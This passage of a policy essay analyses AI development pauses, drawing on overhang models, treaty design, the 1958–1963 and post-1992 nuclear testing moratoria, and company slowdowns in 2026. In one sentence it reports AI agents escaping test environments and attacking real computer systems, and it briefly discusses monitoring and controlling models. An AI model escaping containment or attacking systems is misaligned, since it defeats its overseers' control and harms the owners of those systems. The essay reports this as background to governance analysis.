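Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, worries that many actors could end up waiting just below a cap. The cap stops the front-runners, while cheaper chips and better algorithms let others catch up. After several years, a dozen companies in several countries might be near the cap, up from two or three at the start, and all of them could move ahead when it rose or somebody broke it.

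Gan's results for more evenly matched countries suggest that this would make a pause harder to keep. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the original cost the two countries could not support an agreement even at the start. If they were equal in capability as well, a pause could not work at all if six months of full-speed progress gave a decisive lead. If a decisive lead took 12 months, they could support cooperation until month 12.4. Gan models only two countries. With more, each government would have more rivals to watch.

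Crowding would also hurt preparation. The self-imposed pause that Bostrom favors depends on someone being far enough ahead to take time for precautions at the most dangerous moment. A cap that held everyone at one level for years would erase that lead before then.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, and several of them could push the parties back towards racing. A campaign may intensify competition by drawing attention to AI's strategic importance. It may also unite AI's supporters, and leading companies may then play down the risks and push safety researchers aside. Less scrupulous developers may continue the forbidden work. The list also includes the overhang, military exemptions and cheating on a treaty.

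Other items on the list would undermine preparation. Badly designed rules could create paperwork that displaces real risk reduction. A pause might cause a recession, and people tend to fight harder over resources when they expect a poorer future. Agitation for a pause could turn some people violent and polarise everyone else until careful policy became impossible. The world would also face the dangers of existing AI for longer, including some that better AI might have reduced. If governments ignored the calls for a pause and no catastrophe followed, those who had warned of one would lose credibility.

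Bostrom also worries that a short moratorium might become a permanent ban, and that governments might build a powerful control apparatus to enforce the pause, which would move the world toward totalitarianism.

Bostrom gives no probabilities, and some of his risks can't occur together, since a pause that collapses into a race can't also last forever. He says that even a failed call for a pause might bring more money for AI safety, as a more acceptable alternative to pausing, or get the world to prepare more seriously. This partly supports the idea that urgency leads to preparation, but it concerns the period before a pause, when the demand for one is unmet.

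In a footnote, he explains how a pause might never end. Each time a date for launching advanced AI arrives, people think "not today", like a swimmer hesitating at the edge of cold water. He says competition among several actors would probably prevent this.

That is a reason to expect resumption, but not much of a reason to expect preparation. Competition limits how long the parties can wait, however they use the time. It may even leave less room for safety work, because a developer with a competitor close behind has more to lose from each extra month of testing. Bostrom also makes an exception for a single dominant actor or an international body with broad discretion over timing. A well-enforced treaty would come close to that exception, so the form of pause that best fits the argument about lasting urgency is also one in which Bostrom worries more about endless postponement.

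### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for using a pause is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

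The two countries make the deal in 2029. They declare their compute and stop new training while they negotiate. Training then resumes in audited data centres, where inspectors count chips, and companies open their frontier research to outsiders. In 2035 AI reaches the level of top human experts, and development pauses again until 2040. The scenario places the long pause there because the next step could be very fast. At its default speed, superintelligence would follow only two months later.

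During the pause, the expert-level systems help with alignment research, governance and plans for what comes next, while people decide how far to trust them. In their introduction to an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox describe the decade before 2040 as time for solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping everything reversible. The timing is close to Bostrom's advice to pause late, when there is a capable system to study, although five years is longer than his models usually recommend.

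The authors considered an indefinite halt, which they call Plan S, but they prefer Plan A because they expect any treaty to collapse eventually, as the START agreements on nuclear arms did after about thirty years. If the race is going to restart, they would rather have used the years under the treaty to make progress on alignment with better models. They also think that a longer halt raises the risk of a successful secret project, and that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so. Someone who expected a treaty to be stable and doubted that stronger models would help much with safety should prefer Plan S. In the discussion under the announcement, one author said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

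Plan A holds back algorithms but goes on building data centres, so it needs a way to deal with the overhang. It would put China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, within easy reach of the rival's forces. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own compute before the other could seize it. That would remove the compute half of the overhang when it was most dangerous. But the plan relies on governments destroying some of their most valuable assets during a crisis. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if fast scaling has large benefits, verification is reliable and the threat of destruction works.

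Gan presents his model as a test that Plan A must pass. A five-year pause is far longer than any period in his example, even with cheap monitoring. The comparison isn't exact, because his model covers progress up to AI that is better than top human experts, which is about where Plan A's long pause begins. But the problem he describes would still arise, since the stock of chips would grow for five years while capability stood still. Opening up research might make the problem worse, because faster diffusion should shorten the follower's catch-up time. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens that time by 2.9 months.

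In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that in the scenario the United States makes only good choices while everyone else behaves naturally. The scenario therefore shows what preparation could look like if the American government wanted it, but not whether a growing overhang would make a government want to prepare.

### Planning for the end

If a pause is going to end, the rules for ending it will affect how people use the time. Finke examined how eight agreements or groups of agreements on arms and the environment provide for their own ending. None specifies conditions under which the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave.

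Finke compares several possible conditions for raising a limit on training compute. A fixed date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it has nothing to do with whether AI has become safer. It also lets anyone who wants to influence the decision plan around it. A condition based on progress in safety would be more accurate but much harder to specify. Governments might ask a council of experts whether certain problems had been solved, or require a capable model that didn't produce harmful output even when determined testers tried to make it do so. A long period without AI accidents would be weak evidence, because accidents with existing models say little about stronger ones, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause one.

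Finke recommends a mixture, in which the agreement would last five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. This notice would help with Gan's problem because it would give the other countries time to restart too.

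The model for the five-year stage is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before they agreed on limits. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. But scientists announced the Antarctic ozone hole within two months of the convention's adoption, which probably helped keep governments interested even though nobody had yet proved what caused it. A quiet AI pause might not produce a comparable discovery.

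Finke's design also seems to favour the party that wants to resume. If extending the agreement requires every country's consent, a country that has lost patience can reject the proposed conditions, refuse the extension and wait for the five years to run out. Finke mentions a variation in which a smaller group of countries could approve the move to the next stage. A similar rule for extensions would make it harder for one country to end the pause alone.

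Anton Leicht doubts that politics would hold for that long, arguing in *Press Play to Continue* that pauses fail politically. The incentives described above give him some support. Investors and customers can see what a pause denies them, but the people it protects can't point to a disaster it prevented. A growing overhang also raises the value of what developers could sell if the rules went away. However, AI Impacts found that governments rarely lift restrictions completely. Few of those restrictions covered a technology that a rival power might use to get ahead, so the record is less reassuring about an AI pause than it first appears.

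### A stable pause gives fewer reasons to hurry

The measures that would best sustain a pause would also remove the signals that supposedly keep it urgent. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only because compute grows. If chip production stopped, or if manufacturers switched to inference-only chips as in the hardwired pause, the window would stay at least as long as it was at the start. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred this approach to Plan A's and guessed that heavy restrictions on compute could often gain 15 to 30 years. If good inspections also calmed suspicion, officials would have little new to worry about except changes in algorithms.

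Complacency is a smaller problem for keeping a pause than for using it to do safety research. If compute grows and the perceived danger of a race falls from 40 to 30 per cent, Gan's agreement ends before month 6. If the window stayed at 12 months, the agreement would survive the same fall indefinitely. A pause that stops inputs such as compute from growing can last through a fair amount of complacency, but safety research can't, because someone has to keep funding it.

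One reply is that governments don't need new signals to prepare, because they would have paused over a danger they thought advanced AI posed, and that danger would remain if chips stopped improving. Asteroids offer a rough test, since the danger they pose doesn't grow while people wait and involves no race between rivals. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years, and it reached that goal a few years late. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90 per cent of those more than 140 metres wide by 2020. By then, astronomers had found about 40 per cent, and a space telescope designed to speed up the search was still in early development.

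So a known danger and a target written into law can keep useful work going for decades, though not necessarily on time. AI would be a harder case. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's orbit, but experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI would be, and a pause that prevented anyone from building it would give them little evidence to settle the disagreement. Companies would also have billions of dollars at stake in ending the pause, whereas nobody makes money by leaving asteroids undiscovered.

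The terms of a treaty could partly replace alarm as a reason to prepare. Matched safety research would make preparation an obligation that other countries could check, whether or not voters were paying attention. If governments also made resumption depend on safety results, companies impatient to train again would have a reason to fund the research. Finke expects them to work to meet the condition whatever its purpose, so a badly chosen test would get them their new models without making anyone safer. Inspectors could count the chips and staff assigned to safety research fairly easily, but judging its quality would be much harder.

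## What did the nuclear powers do while testing was paused?

Nuclear testing is the closest precedent for a paused AI race. The countries that stopped were rivals with people in their laboratories who were eager to continue, and none could be sure that the others had stopped. The United States halted all its tests from 1958 to 1961, accepted a treaty in 1963 that allowed only underground tests, and has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992. Each time, officials could spend money on staying ready to test again quickly, or on preparation in the sense used here, such as making weapons safer and a ban easier to verify.

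### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere, and people around the world came to fear the fallout. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how this fear and a unilateral Soviet halt in March 1958 pressed President Eisenhower to stop testing. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The next day Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the other two countries did the same. All three hurried through a last round of tests and had stopped by early November.

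The nuclear powers had no signed treaty and did not build the network. Their negotiators spent almost three years arguing about inspections. The Americans and British lowered their demand from 20 inspections a year to 12, while the Soviet Union would accept only three and wanted what amounted to a veto. Soviet officials called inspection a cover for spying. Khrushchev explained more frankly in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

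American suspicion centred on hidden tests. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter worked out that a bomb in a large underground cavity would shake the ground much less than one packed tightly in rock. Decoupling, as this is known, might let a country secretly carry out a sizeable test and pass it off as a small earthquake. Edward Teller, a founder of the Livermore weapons laboratory, said publicly that the Soviets had been testing underground all along. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), an official history by a scientist who helped run the American tests, reports that the Soviet foreign minister asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk whether he believed Teller's claim. Rusk replied that it was difficult to know, and that a negative was always difficult to prove.

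In August 1961 a panel led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told President Kennedy that the Soviets could have tested in secret, that no evidence showed whether they had, and that the US had no urgent technical need to resume testing. No good evidence of a secret Soviet weapons test during the pause seems to have emerged since.

People who wanted to resume testing used the suspicion anyway. A paper from early 1961 in the State Department's published records argued that continuing the pause without inspections might leave the US abstaining while the Soviets tested. In February, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, urged Kennedy to resume testing if 60 days of negotiation produced no agreement. In July, McNamara warned in *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President’s Adviser on Disarmament* that secret Soviet tests could bring significant advances.

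The directors of the two weapons laboratories disagreed about resuming tests. John Foster of Livermore wanted to test immediately. Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos saw no strong military urgency and expected modest gains, perhaps a doubling of the explosive force per pound in larger weapons. Kennedy asked both men to suppose that the Soviets weren't cheating, and that American underground tests would lead them to test in the atmosphere. Foster would still have resumed testing, but Bradbury and Panofsky would not. Ogle also quotes the historian Arthur Schlesinger's observation that Livermore scientists who had once explained how easily the Soviets could test in caverns now insisted that underground testing was inadequate for the US.

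Both specialists and the public kept paying attention to testing, but after almost three years much of that attention had turned into pressure to resume. In a Gallup poll of July 1961, Americans favoured resuming tests unilaterally by more than two to one.

### What each side had prepared

The United States did make some preparations during the moratorium. The government began Vela, a research programme on detecting nuclear explosions underground and in space. Los Alamos carried out about 35 very small experiments to find out whether an accident could set off a nuclear explosion in an existing weapon. These experiments were safety research, but they also showed how hard it can be to define what a pause forbids. McNamara worried that the Soviets would allow themselves "experiments" that Americans might call tests. According to the State Department's *August 1961*, a list of documents from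 that month, Kennedy approved raising the limit on laboratory experiments to one ton.

American readiness to resume was much patchier. The US had dismantled most of its test facilities in the Pacific, and on 30 June 1961, two months before it needed one, it disbanded the military task force that ran tests there. The Nevada site was in better condition because people had kept working there on other projects, including research on a nuclear-powered rocket and on using explosions for excavation. Officials also charged some weapons-test work there to Vela, so the same tunnels were used for research on enforcing a ban and for plans to resume testing.

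They kept these plans quiet. In May an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, warned that disclosure might suggest the US wasn't negotiating in good faith. After reporters visited the site in July and wrote about the tunnels, Foster argued that there was little left to hide. The commission still told him to do nothing the press could pick up. By the end of August it hadn't bought the cables it needed for its instruments.

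The Soviet Union prepared more deliberately. Andrei Sakharov, one of its leading bomb designers, later wrote that Khrushchev told his scientists on 10 July that tests would resume that autumn. Sakharov passed him a note objecting that this would help the Americans, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. At the end of the month, Khrushchev told Kennedy's disarmament adviser that Soviet scientists were pressing him to test but that he had so far put off deciding. On 28 August, as the Americans presented a last offer in Geneva, Soviet radio warned aircraft to avoid an area of Siberia. Two days later the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, citing Western threats over Berlin and four French tests in the Sahara. France had never joined the moratorium.

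The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. Another 44 explosions followed within 65 days, including the largest bomb ever detonated. American officials had worried for years about missing small tests, while the Soviets had been preparing large ones that were impossible to hide. Unlike the Soviet biological weapons programme, this breakout was public from the start.

### How the US resumed

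Kennedy first joined Britain in proposing a ban on atmospheric tests. After two more Soviet explosions, he ordered underground testing to resume, and the US carried out its first new test on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviets had resumed testing.

The government chose the first shot largely for speed, which helps explain why it looks quick. Bradbury reported that his senior staff thought the plan "insane", because a rushed test would teach them little. An internal review in August had found that the site could support perhaps four tests with reasonable hope of useful measurements.

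The US did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962. Bluegill, a high-altitude test, was meant to show how a nuclear explosion would affect missiles and radar. On the first three attempts, the rocket failed or controllers destroyed it. The fourth succeeded on 26 October, almost 14 months after the Soviet breakout. If Gan's response window had been a year, the US would have managed only a token response in time.

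The four colleagues who finished Ogle's history after his death argue in its epilogue that the US resumed underground testing so quickly through luck rather than planning, because its experienced staff happened to have other work at the test site. They conclude that a country can stay ready to test only if its testing staff keep doing useful, closely related work.

The breakout also made officials less willing to stop again. In *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, September 29*, the Joint Chiefs said the US should test in the atmosphere whether or not the Soviets proposed a new ban. Two weeks later, in *Memorandum from McNamara to the Chairman, Joint Chiefs of Staff, October 12*, McNamara told them to draw up plans urgently. By the following winter, in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to President Kennedy, February 16*, the Chiefs saw an "urgent military requirement" for faster testing.

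Kennedy looked for a middle course in which the US would prepare to test but go ahead only if the Soviets tested in the atmosphere again. An early 1962 paper published by the State Department called this attractive at first sight. Many experts thought it would be safe enough to freeze the technology, even after the Soviet gains of 1961. The paper rejected the idea because nobody would police the freeze. Kennedy gave another reason, that "we cannot keep top flight scientists concentrating on the preparation of an experiment" that might never happen. The US resumed atmospheric testing that spring.

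### The safeguards of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis and fear of fallout brought the two sides back to negotiation. In August 1963 the US, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests, so they no longer had to agree on inspections.

Kennedy needed the Joint Chiefs' support to get the treaty through the Senate. They set out their terms in *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, warning of "the dangers of relaxed military effort" by the US and its allies. The Chiefs expected attention to fade and wanted commitments that would outlast it, and the government promised four.

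| Safeguard | What it served | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Continue underground tests | Weapons development, with some safety work | Roughly 700 more US tests by 1992 |
| B. Maintain the weapons laboratories | Development, safety work and some readiness to resume | Survived |
| C. Stay ready to test in the banned environments | Readiness to resume | Largely lapsed by 1975 |
| D. Improve detection of foreign tests | Preparation | Lasted, with years of neglect |

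Safeguard C turned the lesson of 1961 into policy, and this formal commitment kept a costly readiness programme going for about twelve years. At first the government funded it properly. The Air Force converted aircraft to drop bombs and measure explosions, and crews rehearsed with laboratory staff who had taken part in the 1962 tests. But as a return to atmospheric testing seemed less likely, the money went to other programmes. Even Senator Henry Jackson, a firm supporter of the safeguards, turned to more pressing matters. In 1975 the Air Force withdrew its support, and President Ford removed the word "promptly" from the commitment to resume. Two years later the Joint Chiefs still reported that support for this safeguard was adequate, perhaps because the government had lowered the standard.

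Safeguard D led to more lasting work. The US launched satellites to watch for explosions in space and helped pay for a worldwide network of seismographs. In 1966 scientists tested Latter's idea by setting off a small nuclear device in a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome. The cavity weakened the seismic signal about seventyfold, so decoupling worked, at least for small explosions. Geologists used the same seismographs to study earthquakes, and the data helped establish the theory of plate tectonics. Detection research therefore had users who didn't care about the test ban, unlike the fleet of aircraft kept waiting to drop test bombs.

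The public lost interest much faster. The historian Paul Boyer cites polls in which the share of Americans who called nuclear war the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent in 1964. The danger of war hadn't fallen nearly as much, but the fallout had largely gone, and people had seen their governments act. Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success that also made it easier to develop new weapons, because underground tests became routine. The people who stayed attentive were mainly those whose jobs depended on it, and much of the result was more weapons development.

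In 1985 Robert Thorn, the deputy director of Los Alamos, told a congressional panel that its designers had been too confident in their calculations during the earlier moratorium. They had approved some weapons without testing them, and some of these failed after 1961. He also described a later warhead that had been fully certified. Most of those involved saw no need for another test, but a few persuaded the rest to try it under conditions that earlier tests hadn't covered. The warhead failed dramatically, after production had already begun. Thorn was arguing against a test ban and had an obvious interest in continued testing, but his examples show how people can work carefully for years during a pause without discovering that some of their work is wrong.

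### Stockpile stewardship since 1992

The current American moratorium began with much less suspicion. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990 and collapsed the following year. The US last tested in September 1992, shortly before Congress imposed a nine-month halt, which President Clinton then extended. In 1996 he signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and it has never come into force, but the US has kept to the moratorium.

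Instead of testing, the US government set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program. Each year, scientists take apart a sample of warheads to look for signs of ageing. They fire powerful lasers at tiny targets to recreate some of the conditions inside a nuclear explosion, X-ray mock warheads as they implode, and compress plutonium in underground experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. They compare the results with computer simulations and with records from more than 1,000 past American tests. Officials report every year on whether the weapons are still safe and reliable and whether testing needs to resume.

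In the 1990s the US government planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on stewardship. By 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, had a weapons budget of about $19 billion. Most of that went on refurbishing warheads and building factories, and roughly $3 billion went on the science and engineering at the centre of stewardship.

The programme has made the halt easier to keep, partly by funding the people most likely to oppose it. In 1961 a laboratory that wanted interesting work had a reason to ask for tests, but after 1992 the laboratories got new machines, large budgets and difficult problems because there were no tests. The programme also addresses Kennedy's worry about bored scientists, since they spend little of their time waiting for a test. A few thousand specialists and the officials who fund them have stayed attentive for more than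 30 years, with little help from the public. Their work has improved understanding of the existing weapons, which counts as preparation to the extent that it makes them safer. It also preserves the skills to design new ones.

Readiness to test has fared worse. NNSA (2007) described an annual review of key positions, as well as exercises for the people who would run an underground test. NNSA (2010) mentioned a corps of retired specialists who could advise and train replacements, and said that readiness work depended on available funding. When the US resumed testing in 1961, it needed two weeks for its first test, but in 2017 the agency estimated that a simple test would take six to ten months to arrange, a fully instrumented one two to three years, and a test of a new capability about five years.

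### Suspicion at very low yields

The argument over cheating is now about explosions too small to detect reliably. The US interprets the 1996 treaty as forbidding any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. In 2019 the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency said that Russia probably wasn't keeping to this standard. According to the Greek news site Reporter, which drew on The Washington Post, White House officials discussed an American test the following year, on the grounds that Russia and China had broken the standard. Both countries denied doing so, and the US did not test.

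At the end of October 2025, shortly before he met Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an episode of their arms control podcast, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant missile tests, and later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary didn't settle which he meant. The energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests wouldn't involve nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin warned that Russia would test if any other country did.

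Experts consulted for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the US resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. The US has carried out more than 20 times as many tests as China, so the halt protects an American lead. Sakharov made roughly the same argument in 1961, with the countries reversed. A leader whose advantage comes from past experiments may prefer a pause because followers have more to learn from new ones.

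In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators that the administration hadn't decided what a testing programme would look like, and he didn't rule out underground explosions. The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests* reports his claim that China had conducted secret tests with yields reaching hundreds of tons, which put the US at an "intolerable disadvantage". China denies testing, and some experts have challenged the claim. Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada, where the US test site is, replied that the US had been able to make sure its weapons work without explosions.

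The US does not appear to have carried out a nuclear test since Trump's instruction. On 30 September 2026 it set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) said the experiment improved its ability to detect small nuclear explosions. Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that it imitated the kind of muffled test that American officials accuse China of conducting. Sixty-seven years after Latter described decoupling, the US was still funding research on how to detect such tests because it suspected a rival of conducting them. That research is real preparation, but some officials were also using the same suspicion as a reason to resume testing.

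### Where the comparison with AI fails

Large nuclear tests are easy to detect. The US knew about the Soviet breakout on the day of the first explosion, and it could let its own readiness decline because it could count on such a warning. Training an AI model produces no shock wave or fallout, so a government might learn about a rival's breakout only when the new model was finished or already in use. Its suspicions would be more like the recent ones about very small nuclear tests, which no one has proved or disproved for years. But a hidden AI project might matter far more than a hidden explosion of a few hundred tons.

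Nuclear weapons also existed before any of these pauses began. In 1961 the US had thousands of them and could deter an attack whether or not it tested again, so it could take more than a year to catch up on high-altitude tests. An AI pause would hold back models that nobody has built. If the first country to build one gained a decisive advantage, a late response might be useless, and officials would have more reason to leave the pause early or stay ready to resume. Safety work would also be harder, because stewardship scientists can take apart the weapons they worry about and consult records of past explosions, whereas AI safety researchers would have to study weaker models and guess how far the results carried over.

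Finally, no consumer market was improving the means of testing. Once the US stopped, its Pacific sites fell into disrepair, and it had to buy cable and reassemble crews to test again. Safeguard C lapsed because readiness cost money and only the government would pay for it. Under an AI pause that allowed companies to run existing models, their customers would pay for the data centres and engineers needed to resume training. Readiness to resume would cost governments very little, while much of the preparation would still depend on public money.

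Computers are a partial exception, because commercial demand made them far more powerful after 1992. This helped nuclear scientists do without tests, since they could simulate more of what had once required a test explosion. But during an AI pause, the same progress in chips would make it easier to train the banned models.

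## What have the AI slowdowns of 2026 shown so far?

AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026, after incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and sometimes attacked real computer systems. In one way, these slowdowns are a better guide to an AI pause than nuclear testing is, because they involve the same technology and some of the same developers. But each company acted alone, the halts to training lasted only weeks, and competitors carried on.

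### What stopped, and for how long

Some of the delays held back training, while others held back only the release of a finished model. Only a halt to training counts as a pause here. A company that delays a release can still use the model internally, including for research on the next one.

OpenAI stopped some of its training in August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, saying it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that this pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They described the pause as something OpenAI did in September, which suggests it is over but doesn't establish when OpenAI resumed or which safeguards it had added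 by then.

Anthropic paused some of its work over the summer, but its longest delay was in releasing Mythos, one of its most capable models, which it held back from February to June. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is very critical of the company. By the end of November, Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. It had limited its own employees' use of one new model while it did more testing and strengthened its controls, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

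On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage in which he gave two main reasons. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

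| Company | What it held back | When | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June | Ended in June |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | In force on 30 November | Better misuse classifiers |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January, or later | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety and security progress |

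Bostrom expects a leader's solo pause to end when a competitor catches up. Both companies clearly had competitors in mind, though neither mentioned them in its conditions for ending a delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because, he said, the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. By those figures, six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

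The delay is only a partial pause. Research and development continue at Anthropic, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project. Researchers can therefore still run smaller experiments and look for better algorithms while the large run is delayed.

### Where the time went

Anthropic's best evidence of preparation is that in recent months it moved dozens of technical employees from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others are now following, including several people who led its capability research, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The first group came mainly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and inference, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic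 pushes next AI model to January*. Moving these people takes expertise away from making models more capable, which Anthropic could have avoided if it wanted only good publicity.

Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* links these fixes to the delay, while Constantin lists them separately. It isn't clear how many date from November, or how many of the issues were serious. Amodei said the number was typical of what companies across the industry find when they use AI to look for vulnerabilities. Much of the improvement may therefore be due to better tools, which would have found the same problems without a delay.

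Some of the work makes it easier for Anthropic to resume, as well as safer. It has built highly restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models, and it will train those models on such clusters. It is improving its pretraining data and the simulated tasks it uses for reinforcement learning, which should help with alignment, but it will also use them to train the next model. Mathur reports that before Anthropic uses important new algorithms in training, it is also checking whether they would make models less safe or harder to monitor. The tunnels at the Nevada test site served a similar mix of purposes during the nuclear moratorium.

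In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his first essay on the subject, Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compared studying them to learn about alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well. This is close to Bostrom's advice to pause late. But six weeks is only about 6 to 12 per cent of the year or two Amodei hoped for.

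So far there is more evidence of preparation than of pressure to resume early, though some pressure exists. Anthropic went public on 19 November. Tech Trenches notes that it warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* likewise describes the company as trying to keep its safety values while managing Wall Street's expectations.

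The company's shares rose despite the delay, closing 15.9 per cent higher on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to an Associated Press report carried by the American television station WPXI. This is weak evidence that investors approved, because funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day. Investors may also have decided that six weeks was too short to matter.

### How much six weeks holds back

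In the AI Futures Project's model of how different restrictions affect AI progress, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Even so, Anthropic would make up more than nine-tenths of the lost time.

This is a simulation, and nobody can compare it with what Anthropic would have done otherwise. But it fits the first of Stein-Perlman's two views, that after a pause a developer soon returns to its earlier path. It also shows how much the effect of a pause depends on which work continues, in this case research on algorithms.

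The delay is far too short to create a large overhang. At recent rates, effective compute would grow about 46-fold in two years, but only about 25 per cent in six weeks. If each tenfold increase brings a similar gain, a 25 per cent increase brings about a tenth of that gain. Neither the public nor an intelligence service would have much reason to worry about a jump of that size.

Progress inside Anthropic may be speeding up, however. The company invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to review its internal data and interview its staff. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the report carried by WPXI. METR's researchers believed that AI assistance caused much of the acceleration. The estimate covers one kind of task at one company, and the share due to AI is the researchers'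 judgement.

If METR is right, six weeks now brings about as much of this progress as 12 weeks did a year earlier. That gives Amodei some grounds for calling the delay substantial. It also means the algorithmic part of an overhang could grow faster than past averages suggest, because existing models can keep helping with research during a halt to pretraining.

Anthropic's other new measure deals with this problem more directly. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Work on safety is exempt. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next ones. He called the waiting period an experiment and said it might get longer. He wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

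The delays could add up because a company would have to wait after each new model. Lifland's projections use two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Median delay to automated AI research | Median delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

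The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The figures for 14 days assume that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. The figures are medians from very wide ranges, but the comparison is still useful because a rule that sounds minor could do more than the delay that made the headlines. Lifland also sees some value in a company practicing with waiting periods before it needs longer ones.

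### Continued racing

While Anthropic and OpenAI slowed parts of their work, Google kept releasing models. It released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts articles from elsewhere. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Constantin reports that on 29 November, a day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's progress to self-improvement.

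These releases show that Google didn't wait, but not that it sped up to exploit its competitors' delays. It must have begun training at least the earlier models before anyone knew about Anthropic's plans. A six-week gap would also have given a company little time to take advantage of it.

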